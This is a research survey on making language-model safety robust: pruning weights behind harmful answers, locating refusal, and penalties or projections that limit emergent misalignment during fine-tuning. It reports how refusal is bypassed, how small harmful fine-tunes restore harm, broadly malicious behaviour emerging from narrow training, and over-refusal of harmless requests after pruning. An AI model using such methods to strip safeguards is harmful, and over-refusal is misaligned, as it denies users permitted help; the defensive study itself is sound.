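Orgad and colleagues found that pruning the weights chosen for one category of harm, such as malware, substantially reduced harmful answers in all the other categories they tested, such as hate speech. This suggests that different kinds of harm depend at least partly on the same weights.

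The weights selected for two harmful categories also overlapped more with each other than with those selected for factual questions, where the overlap was close to zero. Both results suggest that many kinds of harmful answer share some weights. Every category involved complying with an openly harmful request, so the results do not show that all harmful behaviour shares them.

### Random and next-ranked weights

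As a control, Orgad and colleagues removed randomly chosen weights, matching the targeted weights in size and in number within each matrix. This changed neither harmful answers nor general ability, so the targeted effect did not come from the number or size of the weights removed. The control is a weak test of selectivity, though, because removing a thousandth of a percent or less of a model's weights at random does almost nothing to any behaviour.

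A harder comparison kept the highest-scoring weights and removed an equal number ranked just below them. This also reduced harmful answers, but less than removing the top group did. The gap was particularly clear in the stricter test and in the Qwen models. In Llama the gap was modest, and removing the next-ranked weights damaged instruction following more. The score is therefore useful for ranking weights, but some weights below the chosen cutoff also contribute to harmful answers.

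### Producing harm and recognising it

A model that cannot write malware might still need to recognise a request for it. After pruning, both Llama and the smaller Qwen model refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, so Orgad and colleagues bypassed refusal again to test what the models could still do.

| Ability | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen-14B before | Qwen-14B after |
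|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer, score from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Explanation of harm, score from 1 to 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests wrongly called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

The models lost far more of their ability to produce harmful answers than of their ability to explain or recognise harm. Orgad and colleagues describe the latter two abilities as largely intact, which is more accurate for explaining harm than for recognising it. Llama became noticeably worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and called almost a third of the harmless ones harmful.

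The weights that supported producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm hardly overlapped. However, the researchers could not remove only Llama's ability to detect harm, because its factual accuracy and the coherence of its text also fell as they removed more of the weights behind that ability.

Factual knowledge was also hard to isolate. When Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to general-knowledge answers, harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy, so the method does not automatically isolate whatever behaviour it targets. But factual recall is a demanding comparison because models use it in many tasks, including harmful ones. A narrower skill, such as writing limericks, would be a fairer test of whether harmful answers are unusually easy to separate from other behaviour.

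### What further training brings back

Pruning removed weights that the models used to produce harmful answers, but not all their information about harmful subjects. After fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models regained much, but not all, of their ability to produce such answers. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to someone with bad intentions. After the same fine-tuning, each unpruned model had a median score of 9, while more of the pruned models' answers scored between 1 and 4. Some had the format of a harmful answer but no usable content.

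Fine-tuning on harmless instructions also weakened safety, which matters more for ordinary users who adapt a model to their own work. The table shows harm scores after this fine-tuning, with no further attempt to bypass refusal.

| Model | Unpruned | Pruned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 0.04 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.22 | 0.15 | 32% |

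Llama kept most of its advantage from pruning, but the largest model kept only about a third of its reduction relative to its unpruned counterpart. Three models from two families are too few to establish that durability falls with size, but the results show that durability can be poor even when nobody is trying to undo the change.

### How separation grows during training

The same method worked much less well on some models without safety training. To find out when the difference arises, Orgad and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harm scores that pruning achieved without lowering factual accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

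| Stage | Lighter test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | not tested |
| Further pretraining on selected data | 55% | not tested |
| Training on longer texts | 78% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

In models fine-tuned on example answers, pruning mainly increased refusals, and much of the benefit therefore disappeared in the stricter test. After training on preferences, pruning also impaired the answers themselves. One possible reason is that preference training penalises harmful answers directly, whereas the earlier fine-tuning only trains the model on good ones.

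The ten-point limit behind these percentages allows a considerable loss of ability. OLMo-3 answered only 33 to 45% of the factual questions correctly before pruning, so losing ten points removes between a fifth and a third of its score. With a five-point limit, the reduction in the stricter test was 83% after preference training and 73% after reinforcement learning.

Each stage also starts from the model that the previous one produced, so the stages differ in more than their type of training. Orgad and colleagues accept that a controlled study would be needed to identify the cause. The two Qwen models without instruction tuning complicate the pattern further, because they already allowed reductions of more than 90% in the lighter test. They also refused 40% and 48% of harmful requests, perhaps because their pretraining text included refusals.

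Targeted removal also seems to work better in larger models. Among Qwen2.5 instruction models, pruning could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion it did so only with a large loss of general ability. Separation was best at 14 and 32 billion. No one has tested whether this pattern continues in models close to the size of current frontier systems.

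### Pruning before harmful fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues also asked whether removing weights in advance could stop narrow harmful training from causing emergent misalignment. For the training, they used 6,000 examples each of bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports and risky financial advice.

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples from one subject.
2. The copy answered the prompts from the remaining 1,000 examples.
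3. The researchers used those answers to score the original model's weights, then removed the highest-scoring ones that harmless tasks did not need.
4. They fine-tuned the pruned original on the same 5,000 examples, or on examples from another subject.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the fine-tuning subject. Pruning reduced the rate of such answers in all three models and for all three subjects. Removing weights chosen with one subject often protected against the effect of training on another, while removing random weights of the same size did not.

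The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour. On the prompts used to choose the weights, they gave bad advice about as often as unpruned models after the same training. Pruning therefore mostly limited how far the behaviour spread. It also did some harm, most clearly in Qwen2.5-14B, whose coding scores dropped substantially after pruning based on the extreme-sports data.

The results within a single subject probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the pruning settings that gave the least emergent misalignment on that subject. Transfer to a different subject is stronger evidence. The method also needs examples of the harmful training data, or of something similar, before training. Penalties applied during fine-tuning can also limit emergent misalignment.

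These experiments also weaken one explanation of emergent misalignment. The first version of the paper proposed that the effects of narrow harmful training spread because the training changes the same compact mechanism that produces harmful answers. But removing the weights used to answer harmful requests only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, and the reduction was much smaller than when the weights were chosen using the bad advice. The two behaviours may share some weights, but they seem to depend largely on different ones.

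### A larger cut that mostly increases refusal

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* removes about 3% of a model's parameters, thousands of times the share that Orgad and colleagues removed. It computes each weight's Wanda score separately on unsafe and safe answers, leaving out the prompts, and divides the unsafe score by the safe score. A weight that scores 6 on unsafe answers and 2 on safe ones has a ratio of 3, so the method removes it before a weight that scores 10 on both.

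The method then removes weights in steps, each of which takes 10% of the weights from one matrix and recomputes the scores. A search compares several possible sequences of steps. Removing 3% of the weights in a single pass from all parts of Mistral-7B lowered the quality of its ordinary answers from 8.07 to 2.70 out of 10, while the gradual search lowered it only to 7.13.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Quality of ordinary answers |
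|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small, 23B | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

In Mistral-7B, pruning raised the refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 55.7 to 93.2%. It also doubled refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so much of the gain came from the model refusing more in general. Pruning also raised the loss on the first token of unsafe answers and lowered it on typical refusal phrases, which again suggests that pruning changed how the model begins its answers.

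Over-refusal did not always increase. In a Llama 3 model that had lost some of its safety training through later fine-tuning, unsafe answers fell from 20.2% to 3.7% and refusals of harmless requests fell from 43.0% to 24.3%. But the quality of its ordinary answers fell from 8.61 to 7.13.

The method's main advantages are practical, as it needs no gradients and its fastest version pruned Mistral-7B in under eight minutes with 18 gigabytes of memory. The study by Orgad and colleagues offers stronger evidence about what pruning removes, because it tested for harmful answers with refusal disabled and compared pruning the targeted weights with pruning matched random ones.

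### Where refusal is located

To find the weights behind refusal, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a related model without that training, then counted how many harmful requests the second model refused. They did this with two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Copying the MLP weights transferred much more refusal than copying the attention weights. For one pair of models, the model refused 61 of 100 harmful requests with the copied MLP weights and 8 with the copied attention weights. It also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests with the copied MLP weights and 2 with the copied attention weights. The two original models had disagreed on all of these requests, so the rates do not apply to requests in general.

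Zong and colleagues next divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added one block at a time, each time choosing the one that increased refusal most. Layers 8 to 11, counting from 0, came first in all six searches. This block is somewhat before the middle of the models, which have 28 or 32 layers.

The evidence for a single location is weaker than it looks from the result of six out of six. On the 100 harmful requests, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 refusals, and the next best block produced 11. In the other pair of models, no single block produced more than 2 refusals out of 30. On one test set no block produced any refusals, so the researchers chose between the blocks by counting other kinds of safe answer.

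Adding more safety-trained blocks did not always help. With six blocks from one safety-trained model, its partner model refused 24 of 30 harmful requests and 9 of 30 harmless ones. With a seventh, it refused 19 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The blocks were trained together with the rest of their original model, including its attention weights, and may work differently without it.

Orgad and colleagues removed weights instead of adding them, and found that refusal depended on five to seven consecutive layers in each of their models, or 11 to 16% of all layers. The two results are compatible because removing one necessary part of a mechanism can stop it from working, even if copying that part into another model is not enough to reproduce the mechanism there.

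The weights behind harmful answers, by contrast, are few but spread across much of the network. In both Qwen models, pruning the chosen weights in any consecutive half of the layers had much less effect than pruning them in every layer. In Llama, pruning them in half the layers was enough, but pruning them in a quarter was not.

### Making safety less dependent on a few parts

Safety behaviour can rest on a small share of a model's weights, which makes it fragile. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko try to spread it more widely by removing safety neurons during fine-tuning, starting with the most important and removing more at regular intervals until all those they identified are gone. They restore these neurons at the end, so the finished model has both its original safety neurons and whatever the rest of the network learned without them.

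The training used 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, along with 1,000 harmless examples to preserve general ability. The researchers then repeated the search for safety neurons in the finished model and tested how harmful it became without them. A comparison on Gemma-2-2B shows which parts of the method helped, with harm scored from 0 to 1:

| Training before the test | Harm score |
|---|---|
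| None | 0.71 |
| Preference training, nothing removed | 0.52 |
| Random neurons removed gradually | 0.50 |
| All safety neurons removed at the start | 0.38 |
| Safety neurons removed gradually | 0.23 |

Removing random neurons gave almost no benefit beyond ordinary preference training, so the benefit came from removing neurons linked to safety. In the three other models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the full method lowered the score from 0.74–0.81 to 0.11–0.33. Removing up to three times as many neurons in the test raised scores across the four models to only 0.25–0.39.

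The models also became more resistant to jailbreaks that change only the wording of a request, although the training included no examples of these. Across ten kinds of such jailbreaks, the average share of requests fulfilled fell from 48% to 18% in Llama-3-8B and from 69% to 27% in Qwen-3-4B. The additional safety training may explain part of this drop. The comparison in the table above does not rule this out, because it covers only attacks that remove neurons.

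General ability changed little. The largest fall on any benchmark was 3.7 percentage points, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 9 to 14 points. Refusal rates on 100 harmless prompts from XSTest stayed between 1 and 4%. But the training data included the other 150 safe prompts from that test, so the models may refuse other kinds of harmless requests more often. The financial questions that showed Llama's over-refusal would be a useful test of this.

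Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used the attacks that no longer worked to infer how widely safety is spread in the new models, but did not measure it directly. Their methods for finding safety neurons can miss some and wrongly include others. They also did not test harmful fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether safety that survives the loss of neurons would also survive further training.

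## Penalties during fine-tuning aimed at one trait

Pruning a model before a narrow harmful fine-tune can limit how far the harm spreads. A penalty applied during the fine-tune removes no weights but changes which solution training reaches. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data have a practical reason to use such penalties, because they control the training procedure but may miss subtle harm in a customer's examples.

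### Holding a model close to its starting point

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on four datasets of 6,000 harmful examples each. One contains code with hidden security flaws, and the other three contain bad legal, medical and security advice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples from one dataset at a time, and repeated most of the experiments on the 32-billion-parameter version. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. A judge model scored the fine-tuned models' answers to eight general questions, each asked in three formats.

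The first defence is a KL penalty:

task loss + λ × KL(new model, original model)

Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL term on the harmful training examples, with λ set to 0.1. The penalty therefore limits how far the model's predictions move on those examples, but does not cover the general questions used in the test.

The second defence, LDIFS, penalises internal distance instead:

task loss + λ × ‖x − x₀‖²

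Here x is the vector formed by concatenating the residual stream vectors of every token at every fifth layer, and x₀ is the corresponding vector from the original model. The penalty is meant to stop models from forgetting concepts during fine-tuning.

The third, preventive steering, is not a penalty but has the same purpose. It uses a persona vector, a direction in the residual stream linked to a character trait. To find the vector for "evil", the researchers have the model answer the same questions under two system prompts, one evil and one helpful. They discard questions on which the prompts did not have the intended effect, then average the activations over each answer's tokens:

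persona vector = average activation in evil answers − average activation in helpful answers

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed adding a vector for the trait, scaled by α, to the activations at one layer during fine-tuning and no longer adding it once training ends. They reasoned that if the vector already supplies the trait, the harmful examples put less pressure on the weights to learn it.

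The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the general questions from the 7-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the share was 0.1%.

| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | LDIFS | Preventive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% | 0.2% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% | 1.8% |

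Each figure comes from a single run. Another table in the paper lists 3.0% for the KL penalty on the legal data at the same strength, so a difference of a percentage point between two methods means little. The gap between LDIFS and the other two methods is far larger and appears on the three datasets that caused the most misalignment.

Neither successful defence was fully selective. Kaczér and colleagues also asked 30 held-out questions from each training subject, where a selective method would leave the narrow bad behaviour in place. The KL penalty reduced misaligned answers to these questions by 31% (medical) to 62% (legal). Preventive steering hardly changed the rate of insecure code, but it cut bad legal advice from 22.7% to 3.9%. In the larger model, the same steering strength cut bad medical advice from 64% to 3%. These defences might therefore also make it harder for a customer to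 teach the model something equally unusual but harmless.

### Whether LDIFS failed because of its strength or its form

A KL penalty acts on the model's output probabilities, so it opposes any change in the model's answers to the training examples, wherever in the network that change arises. On the medical data, raising the penalty's weight λ from 0.03 to 0.1 lowered broad misalignment from 10.3% to 1.6%, while bad medical advice fell only from 52.5% to 35.8%. Raising λ to 0.3 removed the broad misalignment but also reduced bad advice to 6.6%. Some values of λ therefore remove most of the broad misalignment while leaving much of the bad advice, though the range of such values was narrower on the legal data.

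LDIFS shows no such response across the five strengths Kaczér and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 1.0. On the legal data, broad misalignment stayed between 25% and 27%, and bad legal advice between 20% and 22%. A penalty strong enough to hold the activations in place should have slowed the learning of bad advice too. Since LDIFS slowed neither, it was probably having almost no effect on training, even at the highest strength tried, so the experiment is a poor test of the idea behind it. The λ values for the two penalties are also not comparable, because a squared distance and a KL divergence have different units.

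LDIFS may also be less effective because it penalises movement in all directions equally. Suppose fine-tuning shifts a residual vector by 10 units, with a component of 1 unit along the direction of an unwanted trait. The squared distance is 100, and the trait accounts for 1 of that. Removing the trait completely would lower the penalty by only 1%, so the penalty would mostly discourage other changes, including those the task requires. A much stronger LDIFS penalty would probably reduce misalignment, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much.

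### Penalising twenty internal features

Another experiment shows that penalties on a model's internals can work. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised only 20 internal features, which they found with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands.

1. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then listed the features at layer 20 whose average activation had changed most.
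2. They added each candidate feature to the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and steered the misaligned model the other way to see whether that repaired it.
3. They ranked the features that passed by how strongly each could change behaviour before the text became incoherent, and kept 20.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, with activation z in the new model and z₀ in the original, the penalty on each token is

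max(0, z − z₀)²

If the original activation is 2, a rise to 5 adds a penalty of 9 and a fall to 1 adds none. For features whose activation falls with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead. The rest of the model can change freely.

Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to general prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing all the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence.

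Penalising the features found with bad financial advice also worked for training data on other subjects. Averaged over six kinds of harmful data, one setting reduced broad misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and the narrow trained behaviour fell by about 4%. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, reduced misalignment only partly at best. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found large reductions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model on which LDIFS had failed. An internal penalty can therefore work on that model if it covers the right features and is strong enough.

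The main results come from one pass through the data. Over further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this, so the model had not simply learned to undo the restriction there. Replacing the fine-tuned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's during generation removed the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through layer 20, most likely through features that the penalty did not cover. A new search found more such features at that layer, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

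### What the defences cost

A KL penalty discourages all changes in the model's predictions, including useful ones. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems that give the symbols new meanings. In the easiest version, plus and times are swapped, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three altered versions from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0%, 1% and 0%. LDIFS and preventive steering did not interfere with this learning, although for LDIFS this may only be another sign that it had little effect.

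Redefined arithmetic is an extreme case because the penalty discourages the model from moving away from answers that the task counts as wrong. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language the original model could not handle at all, the KL-penalised model scored 44.6%, against 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would interfere with real tasks.

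Preventive steering failed in reinforcement learning, a different kind of training in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this way on school mathematics, with three runs per setting.

| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7% |
| With steering, α = 1 | 66.0% |
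| With steering, α = 5 | 38.3% |
| With KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 87.7% |
| With KL penalty, strength 1.0 | 61.3% |

When the evil vector was added during training, the reward collapsed and the model stopped producing correct answers, probably because there were then almost no good answers to reinforce. In ordinary fine-tuning, the dataset supplies the correct answers, so a disturbed model can still learn from them.

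Mixing ordinary, harmless examples into the harmful data did best overall in the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, although it is not a penalty. They chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. They left out refusals, which had made the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions less coherent. Adding 5% of such data reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average, close to the 97% for preventive steering, and left the narrow behaviour intact on all four datasets. However, 11 to 15% of answers were incoherent, against 0.5 to 2.3% under the KL penalty. The larger model also needed more of the data. After training on bad medical advice, 7.9% of its answers were still misaligned with 5% added, and 0.4% with 50% added.

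The benefit of a KL penalty is harder to see when the training data are harmless. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed virtually no change on the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) after KL-penalised training on school mathematics. But most shifts under other training methods were also too small to distinguish from noise, except in the longer runs.

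### An output penalty aimed at one trait

A penalty on outputs can also be selective. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied models that pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, so filtering the data by content cannot catch the trait. A teacher model with a malicious system prompt writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers starts to give malicious answers to ordinary questions.

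Liu and colleagues built a set of fixed test answers and measured the probabilities that the student gives them. A weighted sum of the changes in log probability, written c, estimates how far the student has moved towards the malicious teacher. The added penalty is

λ × [max(0, c − upper limit)² + max(0, lower limit − c)²]

The penalty is zero between the two limits, so training proceeds as usual there. With limits of −1 and 1, a student that drifts to 0.8 incurs no penalty, and one that drifts to 3 incurs a penalty of 4λ. Malicious answers fell from 29.6% to 6.5%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The method works only for a trait the developer has anticipated, because the weights in the sum come from comparing the suspected malicious prompt with neutral ones.

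### Whether a small update favours broad misalignment

KL and LDIFS limit how far a model's predictions or activations move. A simpler option is to limit how far its weights move, but this could make emergent misalignment worse. According to a summary by Kaczér and colleagues, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment by general misalignment being an easier solution than misalignment in one subject only. The general solution takes a smaller change to the weights, measured by its norm, and is more stable.

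If so, a norm penalty would further favour the broad solution, just as weight decay favours the more efficient circuit in the explanation of grokking.

The relevant quantity is how much fine-tuning changes the weights, not how large they are. When a developer fine-tunes all the weights, ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero instead of towards their starting values, so it does not penalise the change directly. In LoRA, decay acts only on the added matrices, which make up the change, so ordinary weight decay is already a penalty of the suspect kind. Kaczér and colleagues used a decay of 0.01 and did not vary it.

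The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (2026). They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, with a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights.

| Penalty strength | Broadly misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | not stated |
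| 0.001 | 0.62% | not stated |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0% |

The rise from 0.12% to 1.12% is in the predicted direction, but it is a change from one answer in 800 to nine. A model fine-tuned on good medical advice scored 1.0% on the same test, so the highest figure is about the background rate. The penalty that produced this figure had also eliminated the narrow behaviour, so there was nothing harmful left to generalise. The unpenalised model was not broadly misaligned, so the experiment could only test whether a penalty creates broad misalignment. It was also a single run on a single dataset. Soligo and colleagues' result gives a reason to expect that a norm penalty could favour broad misalignment, but a proper test would vary the penalty on data that do cause it, which none of these studies did.

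Drake and Eberstadt found that a different limit on the update, restricting its rank with LoRA, makes broad misalignment more common. They varied the rank while training on the same insecure code. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and was about 0.3% with full fine-tuning. But the model wrote insecure code more often at rank 64 than at rank 1. They suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn a separate solution for insecure code, so training relies instead on a "misaligned persona" that the model already contains.

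The pattern does not hold for every model size or dataset. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, so removing the limit on rank does not always prevent misalignment. The full fine-tuning result on insecure code held across four runs, but the result at each LoRA rank comes from a single run.

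### Penalising movement along a persona vector

Chen and colleagues tried to defend against harmful fine-tuning by penalising movement along a persona vector, on the premise that this is the direction in which such fine-tuning moves a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* lists this defence as a failure, because the model learned to represent the same trait along other directions.

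A model can satisfy a penalty on an internal measurement without losing the behaviour that the measurement was supposed to track. Suppose a later layer produces harmful answers in proportion to a + b, where a is the activation along the persona vector and b is the activation along some other direction, and the loss on the training data is lowest when a + b = 4. Without a penalty, training might reach a = 4 and b = 0. With a penalty on a, the solution a = 0 and b = 4 has a lower total loss and produces identical answers.

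### Removing the direction during training

Concept-ablation fine-tuning, developed by Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025), removes the unwanted direction instead of penalising it. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, then on every forward pass during training the method replaces the activation h with

h − (h · u) u

If u points along the first axis, the projection turns an activation of (3, 4) into (0, 4). Later parts of the network don't receive the first component, so training cannot lower the loss by changing it. After training, the developer removes the projection step and uses the model normally.

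Casademunt and colleagues found their directions with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which activations vary most. Drake and Eberstadt report that using the principal-component directions reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and sixfold in a Mistral model. Finding the directions requires a model that has already become misaligned, which is a practical drawback.

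Drake and Eberstadt ran a simpler version with one direction, the difference between average activations in misaligned and aligned answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA at rank 32. When they projected out this direction, 2.0% of coherent answers in ordinary prose were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction. The narrow behaviour mostly remained, with insecure code at 8.0%, compared with 10.4% for the random direction. They ran each setting once.

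*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a larger effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, the same responses were run through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions. Projecting these directions out during fine-tuning on bad advice lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

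The narrow behaviour also disappeared, its score falling from 0.90 to 0. That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes all answers look aligned would lower it. A model fine-tuned on harmless data under the same projection got a full score, but the paper does not count this as independent evidence and does not test the projected model's general capability. The projection might therefore have removed the model's ability to portray any character, not only its tendency to become a bad one.

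The effect depended heavily on where the projection was applied. Removing the directions from the weight gradients, so that training could not change the weights along them, left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the filter. Removing them from the activations of an already misaligned model reduced misalignment by only about a third.

### Why steering away backfired

Pushing a model away from the persona during training had the opposite effect from projecting the persona out, although the two methods sound similar. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona vector from the activations while fine-tuning all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51% in the first run, and from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs. Subtracting a random vector of the same size gave 15 to 19%, so general disturbance cannot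 explain the increase.

Drake and Eberstadt explain the increase as compensation. Subtraction pushes the activation along the persona direction below its normal value, and the optimiser then raises it again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* repeats this explanation and stresses that projection is a different operation. Projection fixes the activation along that direction at zero regardless of the weights, so it should leave nothing to compensate for.

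Suppose the training data favour an activation of 3 along the persona direction. During training, this activation is the sum of what the weights produce and any amount the experimenter adds.

| During training | What the weights learn to supply | Activation after the intervention ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 3 | 3 |
| Persona vector added, +5 | −2 | −2 |
| Persona vector subtracted, −4 | 7 | 7 |
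| Direction projected out | no pressure to change | close to the starting value |

The second row is preventive steering and the third is the intervention that backfired. The two are opposites, and in both the effect appears only after the experimenter stops intervening. Real models can also use other directions, as the failed penalty showed, so the figures illustrate only the sign of each effect, not its size.

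Drake and Eberstadt also argue that the training data matter, and that removing the persona works when the harm in the data is hidden, as in insecure code, but can backfire when it is open, as in bad medical advice. Their experiments cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the operation, because they projected the persona out in one case and subtracted it in the other, with different model sizes and fine-tuning methods. In the 14-billion-parameter model, projection reduced misalignment to zero even though the data were openly bad advice, which suggests that the operation matters. Running both operations on one model with the same data would settle the question.

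## Training a model to have a chosen internal structure

A developer can penalise or project out a persona direction only after finding it. The developer can instead decide during training where the model will store something, or which of its parts may connect. The developer would then know the location before anyone needed to read or remove what is stored there.

### Groups of neurons with few links between them

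A network is clusterable if its neurons divide into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. One simple measure is the share of squared weights that lie within groups. If the squared weights inside groups add up to 6 and those between groups add up to 2, the clusterability is 0.75. Training can raise it by minimising

task loss − λ × clusterability

The neurons of an untrained layer are interchangeable, so the experimenter can assign them to groups arbitrarily.

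L1 and L2 penalties do not encourage any particular arrangement of neurons within a layer. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Seeing is Believing* that shuffling a layer's neurons leaves both the task loss and these penalties unchanged. Their method gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections more than short ones. If the penalty is a weight's size times the connection's length, a weight of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.5 at length 1 and 2 at length 4. The method also swaps neurons during training to shorten connections. On simple tasks, such as computing a formula, it produced networks with visible modules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies a similar penalty in reinforcement learning.

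Networks trained without any penalty still have some of this structure. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) reports that trained networks are usually more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than networks with the same weights shuffled. But *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes the clusters in pretrained models as highly enmeshed.

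Methods that promote clusterability reduced accuracy only slightly in networks made entirely of MLP layers. This result does not establish whether the loss would also be small in a large language model.

### Whether the groups match functions

A group of neurons with few connections to the rest of the network does not necessarily have a function that a person would recognise. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests for one by switching groups off and by examining which inputs activate them. Filan used the same two approaches on image classifiers, comparing each group with random neurons from the same layer. Some of the groups found by clustering were important to performance, and some contained neurons that responded to consistent features of the images, but not every group passed the tests.

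Those groups came from ordinary networks. When Golechha and colleagues trained models with a clusterability loss, the models formed smaller circuits, but their groups did not become more specialised by task. The loss limits the links between groups but does not constrain what each group does. Four groups could each do part of the computation for every task and still exchange little information. The loss can therefore make a model easier to separate into parts without making any part correspond to a skill.

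### Skills that share neurons

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to turn a general model into a smaller one that keeps a single skill. This is easy only if that skill has its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues began with an artificial task on strings of bits. Some bits select a subtask, and for each subtask the network must say whether an odd or even number of certain other bits are on. When several subtasks are selected at once, the network must answer for all their bits together, so four subtasks of four bits each make a 16-bit problem. When the training data included the simple subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined problem. When the data contained only the combined problem, none of the 40 did, even after two billion examples. Training on a narrow dataset is therefore not always a substitute for training broadly and then removing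 what isn't needed, although they call their task fairly contrived.

Removing the rest was unreliable too. The researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of subtasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least for one family. Depending on the network's random starting point, this either permanently removed the ability to do the other family or let a little further training partly restore it, because the two families shared neurons.

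A penalty on whole neurons solved this in the toy networks. If g is a group of weights, here everything going into and out of one neuron, the group lasso penalty is

sum over all groups of √(sum of the squared weights in g)

Suppose a task needs one weight of 3 and one of 4. The group penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5 if both weights belong to the same neuron and 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to different neurons. In both cases, an L1 penalty is 7 and an L2 penalty is 9 + 16 = 25. Of the three, only the group penalty favours concentrating a skill in few neurons and pushing the other neurons' weights to zero.

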